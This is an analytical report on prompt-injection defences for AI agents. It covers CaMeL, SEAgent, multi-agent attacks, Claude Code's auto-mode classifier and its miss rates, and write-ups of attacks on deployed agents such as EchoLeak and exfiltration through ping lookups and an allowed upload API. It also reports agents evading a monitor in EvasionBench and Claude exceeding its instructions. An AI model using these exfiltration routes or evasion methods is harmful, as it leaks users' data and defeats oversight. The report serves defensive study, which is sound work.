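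In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) filled part of this gap with an inexpensive automated attacker. A language model receives a ranked list of earlier attack texts with their success rates. It suggests possible reasons why some failed and writes a new text, which the software tries on the protected agent. After six rounds, the software uses the best new text as the attack. The attacker has no access to the agent's model or to information about which defence is running.

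In one example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill. AgentDojo's standard attack text sits inside the bill as a message to the AI assistant, and a filter called PIGuard deletes nearly all of it. AutoDojo's attack text looks like part of the bill, listing a small verification fee, a payee account and a notice that the payment destination has changed. No sentence reads like a command to a machine, so PIGuard lets everything through and the agent pays the attacker.

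The table gives their results for agents running on GPT-4o mini, an older model that is easily fooled, so the differences between defences are easy to see.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
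| DataFilter | A model removes instructions from text | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Plans ahead, and a model judges departures from the plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Checks each call against a generated policy | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that came from untrusted text | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Fixed program with tracked values | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

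The adaptive attacker did well against the filters and much less well against defences that restrict actions. Among those, DRIFT lost the most ground, and it is also the one that asks a model to judge instructions while the agent is running. Across all five models in the main tests, no more than 1.8 per cent of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and the adaptive attack did no better than that. (Several of the researchers also designed ROPE, so its results need outside confirmation more than CaMeL's do.)

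All of the successful attacks on CaMeL were in the travel tasks. Ma and colleagues don't say which attacks these were, but in the travel tasks an attacker can succeed by steering the agent to a particular hotel, which requires no forbidden action.

These results are good evidence for enforcement outside the model, but they have some gaps. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks, which include email, because the agents struggled with the long documents and gave the attacker too little feedback, so the email assistant hasn't been tested against this attacker. The attacker also had only six rounds. AutoDojo counts only AgentDojo's listed goals, so it wouldn't count a case in which a stranger's false but plausible message reaches the chief of staff.

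### The work that CaMeL leaves undone

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67 per cent for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The CaMeL paper's figures differ between versions and come from the system's designers, so tests by other groups with newer models are more informative.

In Ma and colleagues' tests, agents completed 63 to 90 per cent of the tasks without a defence and 26 to 53 per cent with CaMeL and its designers' policies. On four of the five models, CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence did. DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the highest completion rate without a defence and the largest drop with CaMeL, from 89.5 to 38.6 per cent.

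Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, found smaller losses. They used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates questions about industrial equipment to four others. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers expect the loss to keep shrinking as models get better at writing programs, which is plausible, though five models is a small sample. They also ran CaMeL without any policies, so their figures measure the tasks lost by committing to a program in advance. A deployed system would also lose any tasks its policies blocked.

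They traced most failures to that early commitment. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when a tool's output is unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program. It can also continue when it should stop. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for similar ones. The program that requested the data had no check for this and used the data anyway. No attacker was involved, and the answer would have looked normal.

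AgentDyn reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model tested, and that no attack succeeded. With ROPE, GPT-4o mini completed 43.3 per cent of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7 per cent without a defence, and the adaptive attack succeeded in 2.9 per cent of cases. ROPE is therefore an alternative to both CaMeL and an unprotected agent, although it gives weaker protection than CaMeL.

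CaMeL was also significantly slower on AgentDojo than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes another defence. *ToolFence* attributes this to the model having to write a whole program instead of a short tool call. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL could take more than ten seconds to process ten emails, though they base this on response times for GPT-4.

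### SEAgent, FIDES and the design patterns

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) present SEAgent in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. The system lets the model choose its actions as usual but tracks the path that leads to each one. It maintains a graph of which agents, tools and databases have passed information to which others. Every tool has labels that indicate, for example, whether it returns unverified outside content and how much damage it could do. The main rule blocks an action that changes something important if unverified outside content lies anywhere on the path to it.

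On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against an agent protected by SEAgent, while 39.1 per cent succeeded against the same agent without it. But Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on other benchmarks, so they don't report how many AgentDojo tasks the protected agent still completed. On API-Bank, a collection of everyday tool-use tasks, the protected agent did slightly better than the unprotected one on tasks with one tool or at least three, and eight points worse on tasks with two. They switched off the labels and rules in the tests with several cooperating agents, so the good results there show only that the rest of the system works.

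The rules would probably stop the email assistant from doing its job. One of them forbids sending email to anyone after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. An assistant that opens a private letter could not forward anything for the rest of the task, even to the chief of staff. This would count as a success in a test that reports only attacks, because the letter stays protected.

FIDES, the system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, can adapt to what the agent finds, like SEAgent, and tracks labels on data, like CaMeL. Its drawback is that restrictive labels spread through everything the model has read.

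Other researchers recommend building agents that do less. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, introduces a paper by eleven authors from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The paper's patterns deliberately stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" in exchange for resistance to injection. For many companies this is probably the best advice available. A company that only wants to sort invoices doesn't need an agent that can do anything else, and engineers can write a short, fixed procedure for that task. The patterns can't help a user who wants a general assistant, because they remove that generality.

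### What gets past a working defence

Even if the interpreter enforces its policy perfectly, a stranger can still influence which permitted actions the agent takes. In the email program, the stranger's message determines whether the quarantined model outputs yes or no, so a convincing fake payment request goes to the chief of staff. Researchers call it branch steering when untrusted data selects among paths the program already contains. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count it as a breach of the guarantee, because the stranger hasn't added a new path.

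The harm branch steering can do depends on the program. The version above gives the quarantined model one message at a time, so a stranger can affect only what happens to their own message. If the program instead gave the model the whole day's mail and requested a list of operational messages, one stranger could add a private letter to the list or keep a real emergency off it. Both programs carry out the user's request with the same tools and recipient. A company could easily tell the privileged model to prefer the first program, but an ordinary access rule does not enforce that preference.

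A stranger may not need to inject an instruction. If a user asks an agent to book the best-reviewed hotel below a certain price, fake reviews can determine which hotel it books. They would fool a careful human assistant too. Separating instructions from data can't fix this, because the fake reviews are data and the agent uses them as the user intended. The damage is smaller than in a theft, since the money still goes to a real hotel within the user's budget.

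Wrong values can do more harm. Ji and colleagues attacked CaMeL in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL wrote the correct program, which read the message and then granted access. But an attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent gave the attacker access. Ji and colleagues mention no policy on the door tool when they describe the attack. A policy that accepted only IDs from a trusted list would have stopped it, so the case shows what happens when CaMeL relies on the fixed program alone. But if the daughter's ID appeared only in the message, that policy would also block the owner's request. The agent would then have to ask the owner, who would have to notice that the ID was wrong.

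Such requests are common, at least in the benchmark. Ma and colleagues sorted 57 of AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. In 17 the user specifies everything, and in 36 the agent has to find a value, such as the amount on a bill. In the remaining four, the user also leaves the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. When GPT-4o mini had no defence, the standard attack succeeded in 43 per cent of cases where the user had specified everything and 88 per cent of cases where the user had left the choice of action open. The second figure is based on only 24 cases.

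CaMeL's privileged model can't write a program for the to-do list because it isn't allowed to read the list. Progent and DRIFT resisted attacks on such tasks, but often because they allowed only read-only tools, which also prevents the agent from carrying out any of the items on the list.

Information can also leak through the agent's behaviour. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that requests a harmless web page repeatedly, with the number of requests equal to a secret number. Each request is permitted, but the site's owner can learn the secret by counting them. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting repetitions or combining many requests into one.

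Finally, a policy can be wrong. SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, contrary to the principle of refusing by default. Its main rule, as printed, checks a label called "integrality", but the label is actually named "integrity". This is presumably a misprint, since SEAgent blocked the attacks in the tests, but in a running system that allows by default, the same mistake could disable a protection without anyone noticing. SEAgent's only two false alarms in the one-round API-Bank tests occurred after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues say that a real deployment could avoid them by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. Since anyone can edit Wikipedia, doing so would let an attacker influence health records and appointments through an article.

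### When one protected agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the origin of a stranger's instruction can be lost when one agent passes it to another, even if each agent has its own CaMeL. They built a system of three agents protected this way: a coordinator, one that reads a database, and one that sends notifications. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but an attacker had put an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

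The first two agents worked as designed, and the planted text never influenced their programs. Then the coordinator included the summary, which still contained the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and emailed the data to the attacker.

They also proved that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data and agents can use the result of one call in the wording of the next. For every such hierarchy, there is a user request for which the untrusted data changes what some agent plans to do, even if every agent is secure by itself. The proof constructs such a request by having one agent read the data and another receive it as part of an instruction.

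Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which that model can't access. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output. With this repair, none of the attacks in their version of AgentDojo succeeded on any of the five models. The average attack success rate had been 12.9 per cent without a defence and 0.2 per cent with a separate CaMeL for each agent. On AssetOpsBench, the repair lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

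The 0.2 per cent figure may understate how common this failure is, because AgentDojo's attacks were written for single agents, not for this weakness. A company that buys several secure agents doesn't necessarily get a secure system, so each connection between agents needs its own check.

### Criticism, replies and use

The CaMeL paper doesn't claim to have solved prompt injection. In a passage Willison quotes, it says that users have to specify and maintain the policies, and that frequent requests for approval tire people out. Willison calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen that claims strong guarantees, but he is "deeply nervous" about policies that users must think about. He says he struggles with access rules even after two decades of working on application security.

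Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) raised more technical objections in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They found that CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of where a value came from. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a stranger's message says so. If the message doesn't, the program skips the line that changes it, and `urgent` keeps its trusted label even though its value depended on the message. They also showed that CaMeL can leak information when it retries a failed program, because each failure may reveal something about the data that caused it.

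Peters-Gill and colleagues accept the first point and say that multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw. They attribute it to the current interpreter rather than the design, and call fixing it important future work. The distinction is fair, but until the interpreter is fixed, the guarantee holds fully only for the design, not for the software people can run. On the second point, they reply that multi-CaMeL never retries.

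Garby and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which untrusted input could affect whether the agent finishes but not its visible actions. This would rule out branch steering, but also an assistant that forwards some strangers' messages and not others, so a useful email assistant would need exceptions to the standard.

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, object that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, although an attacker can talk a user into pasting in malicious text. They also note that CaMeL doesn't inspect what the agent tells its user. If a document contains an instruction to forward it to an outside address, the agent may repeat the instruction in its summary, and the user may follow it. Both points are sound, but Tallam and Miller propose to address them with filters for suspicious text, the kind of defence that adaptive attackers defeat most easily.

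There is little public sign of CaMeL in commercial products as of October 2026, and the experiments above all used research software. The policies may be the biggest obstacle to commercial use. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new policies for each of AgentDyn's three environments. A company with hundreds of internal tools would have far more policies to write and keep up to date.

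## Observations of approval by users and by automatic classifiers

When no rule settles whether an agent may do something, the harness usually asks the user for approval. This protects the user only if they read the request and can tell from it what the action will do. Users of coding agents often approve requests without reading or understanding them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, therefore now uses a classifier as its default reviewer. The classifier is a language model that allows or blocks each action.

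### How people answer permission prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9 per cent. Anthropic's comparison with plans is stronger evidence. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must come from users who want a different plan, so it overstates the difference in attention.

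In a survey of software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 per cent believed they read permission requests carefully. One participant said there was no way to go through all of them. The study compares this to habituation to security warnings, in which people stop paying attention to a warning they have seen many times.

Many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover everything run through Python or a similar language, which permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

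The most direct evidence that frequent prompts weaken user approval as a check comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people protecting their own files may do better. That caveat applies less to the decline over a session, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

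### What a prompt leaves out

Attentive users can also approve harmful actions, because a prompt usually shows a command and not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The paper analysed 290 reports of trouble involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

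An approval prompt could describe an action's consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies rules that people without a software background can set for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. These rules suit tools with one obvious effect, such as making a payment. They are harder to apply to a script, because someone has to work out what it will do before it runs.

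Users can review an email assistant's actions more easily than a coding agent's, because the approval prompt can show the message and the recipient. But a convincing fake payment request looks as genuine in the prompt as in the mailbox.

One conventional remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that restricts access to files and the network. Commands can run inside it largely without interruption, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that prompts fell by 84 per cent. Anthropic went further with Cowork, its agent for office work, by running the agent's code in a virtual machine, because it doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more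 often. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking each step, which works only if they can see the trouble in time.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with review by an automatic classifier. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Its first pass makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If the first pass flags an action, a second pass reasons about it before deciding.

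The classifier compares the action with more than twenty default rules against mass deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logs and similar actions. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of branches on a shared server.

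The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removed the results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent if something looks like an attack. Keeping tool results from the classifier resembles the separation in CaMeL, except that the model choosing the actions still reads the untrusted text.

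Because of this separation, if the agent cancels job 123 and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Similarly, if a user asked an email assistant to reply to everyone who needs an answer, the classifier would receive the addresses without the messages they came from, and it would have little basis for telling a customer from an attacker.

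If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Some fixed rules apply regardless of the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a rule that forbids a tool applies in every mode, and no mode automatically approves recognised commands to delete critical folders unless the user has turned off the prompt for those commands.

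Anthropic defends auto mode by arguing that sandboxes take effort to configure, skipping all checks is unsafe, and people approve nearly everything anyway. It also wants agents to work for hours without interruption. On 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Later versions of Claude Code extended this to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on other plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. The test results it published in August covered only Claude Code, so they provide little evidence of how well the classifier judges emails or bookings.

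### Published error rates

Anthropic has reported how often the classifier misses dangerous actions in several tests.

| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | not stated | 7% |

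The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The first pass alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of them but missed fewer dangerous actions, so Anthropic accepted more risk in exchange for fewer interruptions.

The 17 per cent is the most relevant figure for ordinary use, since those actions came from real sessions. It is also imprecise, because it corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history. Models that write policies in advance have the same difficulty with loosely worded requests.

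In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had approved 800 of these, and they refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Review by people as inattentive as these testers therefore adds almost no protection beyond the classifier's. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11 per cent still got through and wants independent confirmation of the results.

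Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval for risky work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them. Anthropic then used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and the miss rate fell to 7 per cent. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original version had missed.

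Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a press summary of an outside test, reports a much worse result, with auto mode missing 81 per cent of risky actions across 128 scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday work, and a press summary is weak evidence for it. But one reported cause is consistent with auto mode's design. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which auto mode does not send to the classifier, giving up complete mediation for speed.

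### No successes in 720 runs, and four in five

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported on 26 August that an attack whose steps each looked harmless got Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in three of five trials. He also reported that two versions of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five trials.

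Neither result fixes the success rate exactly. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 720, the bound is about 0.4 per cent. But ten runs of one scenario use the same planted text and task, so if the first fails, the others probably will too. If the repetitions add no information, the effective n is 72 and the bound rises to about 4 per cent. The true effective n is somewhere between 72 and 720.

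For Rehberger's trials, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method gives a two-sided interval.

| Result | What counts as independent | 95% bounds on the success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 720 | Every run | 0 to 0.4% |
| 0 of 72 | Each scenario | 0 to 4% |
| 3 of 5 | Every trial | 15 to 95% |
| 4 of 5 | Every trial | 28 to 99% |

Five trials are enough to show that the attack works often, but not whether it works a third of the time or nearly always.

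The intervals don't overlap, but the results are compatible because they describe different things. The commissioned test estimates the average success rate of attacks like the 72 in its set. Rehberger measured the success rate of one line of attack that he had already found to work. If 1 per cent of all possible attacks succeeded reliably, a random set of 72 would contain none of them almost half the time (0.99⁷² ≈ 0.48). An attacker doesn't have to choose at random, and can reuse an attack once it works.

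In Rehberger's attack, the attacker arranges the files and services around the agent so that a sensible action has a harmful effect. Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that this isn't classic prompt injection, because the model never follows an instruction from the attacker. A classifier that compares each action with the user's request may not flag the harmful one.

Another limitation of the commissioned test was that Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models against attackers, re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models and found that attacks that had worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. The result of zero may therefore be partly due to the use of attacks optimised against an older model.

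It also reveals little about the classifier, because auto mode had almost nothing to stop. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 per cent of the time on average. The figures for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are better evidence that automatic review helps. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded in 19.03 per cent of runs with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's automatic reviewer.

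### Where Anthropic puts the boundary

Anthropic did not treat Rehberger's report as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. It said that such a classifier cannot be expected to catch attacks assembled from harmless steps, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and limits on network traffic.

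Anthropic had earlier taken a similar position in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, which recommended isolated environments. In May it called the classifier one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. But its documentation doesn't require isolation for unattended runs in auto mode. Individual developers have to turn isolation on themselves, so those who accept the defaults get the classifier without it.

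Rehberger thinks the zero and the reply send mixed messages. Crosley thinks the reply was honest and that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. Rehberger's complaint is persuasive because people who rely on a default are the least likely to read the documentation on sandboxes.

Claude Code's early September releases stopped auto mode from approving some additional actions by itself, such as attempts to evade network limits, unless the user's settings mark them as expected. Crosley points out that the release notes don't show whether this would have stopped Rehberger's attack. He also cites EvasionBench, a set of 50 tasks that each require an operation a monitor forbids. With no attacker involved, agents given three attempts got around the monitor in up to 88 per cent of cases. Auto mode's limit of three consecutive blocks restricts such retries, but it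 doesn't help when the classifier never blocks an action.

Anthropic's reply concedes a good deal to advocates of conventional security. Although the company has good reason to promote its classifier, it relies on limits outside the model for its firm guarantees, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends. One of its exercises supports that choice. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude Code, among ordinary setup steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had supplied the instruction, a check on the user's intent would not have caught it. Blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped the transfer.

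The reply also does not resolve the objection about allowed channels raised by critics of the conventional view. Cowork's network restrictions permitted traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product needs it to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed the leak with a stricter conventional rule, but only after the researcher reported it. Under that rule, a proxy lets requests through only if they carry the session's own credential.

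## Reports of attacks on deployed agents

Security researchers also attack agents that companies have already released. Their reports describe what access an attacker could use, how data got out and what the vendor changed afterwards. In most of the cases below, a narrower rule would have blocked the reported attack with little inconvenience to users, which supports the case for conventional security engineering. But vendors who closed one route often left a similar one open, and one of the fixes takes away much of the agents' independence.

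### Eleven attacks, sorted by principle

The table below lists the eleven attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts by security principle. Devin, Amp and Cursor are coding agents like Claude Code, and Operator is an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. Terminal DiLLMa is an attack on command-line tools built around a language model, and AI ClickFix targets agents that operate a whole computer. The paper puts all eleven under information flow, so the last column lists only the other principles.

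| Attack | Access the attacker used | Result | Other principles marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Copilot (2024) | Searching the user's mail | Data left in a link that the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | A tool that puts a local web server online | The attacker could open the agent's files | Least privilege |
| Devin, secrets | Shell commands and web browsing | Secrets left in web requests | Least privilege |
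| Cursor | Reading files on the developer's computer | Leak of cloud credentials | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Network commands that need no approval | Secrets left in a name lookup | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | The clipboard and the terminal | The attacker's commands ran | Least privilege, human weak link |
| ChatGPT memory | Saving memories, loading images from any server | Later conversations left in image addresses | Tamper resistance |
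| Amp | Editing the agent's own settings | The attacker's code ran | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Running a script in the user's browser | The attacker took over the account | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Printing control codes to the terminal | Altered clipboard, data left in name lookups | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Browsing sites where the user was logged in | The agent typed personal data into the attacker's page | Human weak link |

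Five of the attacks are not marked for least privilege, but the case descriptions suggest that permission scoping could have helped in two of them. In the attack on ChatGPT's memory, the app could contact any server at any time, whatever the user had asked for, and the description also lists excess privilege as a cause. For Amp, the proposed fix is to stop the agent from editing its own settings file, which is a form of permission scoping. Counting these two, excess access played a part in eight of the eleven attacks.

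In the DeepSeek and terminal attacks, ordinary software executed parts of the model's text. A browser ran a script, and a terminal carried out control codes. Web developers have handled this kind of fault for decades by cleaning text before they display it.

Operator is harder to fix. The user asked it to look into a problem reported on GitHub, where an attacker had planted text that directed it to another site where the user was logged in. Operator copied personal data from the settings page and pasted it into the attacker's page. It could have done this task in a browser without logins, but other tasks need the user's accounts. Fernandes and colleagues reject asking the user to confirm every page, because users may lack the expertise or patience to judge. They prefer sandboxing or information-flow control, but acknowledge that building either for a model remains an open problem.

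Fernandes and colleagues count every attack as a violation of information flow, but this result is less informative than it seems. They define the principle as keeping sensitive information away from untrusted places, yet they count one of the Devin attacks because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown source. By that standard every prompt injection is a violation, so any collection of prompt injections would produce the same result.

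Ten of the eleven hand-picked cases come from Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger's blog, so the sample mostly reflects what one skilled researcher looks for. The blog is also listed among the paper's affiliations.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that anyone could steal data from it by sending an employee an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the employee didn't have to click on anything. They only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The researchers had written the email so that questions on many subjects would do this. This attack is separate from the 2024 Copilot attack in the table.

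Microsoft's three safeguards against such an attack all failed. A classifier for planted instructions let the email through because the message read like a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI. The email's instructions were to put the most sensitive information available into the address of an image. A filter should have removed outside addresses from Copilot's answer, but it recognised only one of the ways to write them.

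The last safeguard was a list of domains from which the employee's browser could load images. One approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address a visitor gave it. The browser contacted Microsoft's server, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the secret. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, another approved Microsoft service, but that route required the employee to accept an invitation.

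Copilot needed permission to read mail and files because employees use it for that. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that it couldn't send email on its own, so the most obvious restriction on an email assistant was already in place. The data leaked because the browser loaded an image from an address the model had written. Few tasks require this, so a rule against it would have blocked this route with little loss of usefulness.

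But customers couldn't add such a rule. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack on Copilot.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the attack in June, and said no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. They also recommend separating outside text from internal documents in the prompt, for instance with tags, which they think could have blocked EchoLeak. Tags alone would probably not have been enough, since similar markers made no difference in Lan and colleagues' tests.

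Ravia wants a stricter rule, under which an email from outside the organisation can't draw on internal data. He compares EchoLeak to a program with few rights that borrows the rights of a more privileged one, which is Hardy's confused deputy again. His rule would stop the attack whatever exits remained. It would also stop Copilot from answering a customer's question with figures from an internal price list. (Aim sells a product meant to detect such violations.)

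### Approvals that covered too much

In May 2025, Claude Code asked users before running most shell commands, but not before reading files in the current project. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Rehberger found in the program a list of commands that also ran without approval. When he asked Claude which of them an attacker could abuse, it picked out four network tools, including ping, which checks whether another computer responds.

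In a demonstration, Rehberger planted instructions in a source file telling Claude Code to read a file of secret keys and run ping on a host name that contained one of them. Ping has to look up the host name first, and that lookup delivered the key to the server that answers for the domain. Name lookups are an allowed channel that people easily overlook. The model refused more direct requests and resisted using domains known for security testing, but it accepted an unfamiliar domain once Rehberger had disguised his goal.

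A coding agent needs to read the project's files, but it rarely needs to contact arbitrary computers, and almost never without asking. *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands. Rehberger reported it on 26 May, and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June. Tighter scoping was therefore enough to stop this attack. Rehberger proposed removing the four commands from the list, but that leaves the decision to users, who approve nearly every prompt they get. A sandbox that looks up only approved domain names would give firmer protection.

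Five months later Rehberger found a list of approved addresses that was too broad. Claude can run code for chat users in a sandbox, and SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that network access was on by default on certain plans. The default setting was called "Package managers only", which suggests access only to sites that distribute software packages, but the first address on the list was Anthropic's own. Anthropic's service accepts file uploads from anyone with an account.

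Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how an attacker could steal a user's chat data. The user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains planted instructions. Claude then saves the user's latest chat to a file and uploads it with the attacker's access key, which sends it to the attacker's account. The destination check allows the upload because the address is on the list of permitted addresses. The attacker could take up to 30 megabytes at a time.

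Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its reporting programme. Five days later the company said that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Rehberger had suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security company PromptArmor used the same method against Cowork in January 2026, in a demonstration with a folder of confidential property files. The proxy that Anthropic eventually added to Cowork does essentially what Rehberger had proposed in October 2025. Anthropic had a description of the problem and a workable fix almost three months before PromptArmor's demonstration.

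InfoQ (2026) concludes that approving a domain gives access to every function reachable through it. No user needs an agent that uploads files to a stranger's account, so a rule that restricts the account as well as the address would not block anything users need in this case. Such a rule is harder to write for a site like GitHub, where a coding agent may legitimately have to publish its work. Rehberger warned that other sites on the default list might allow similar leaks.

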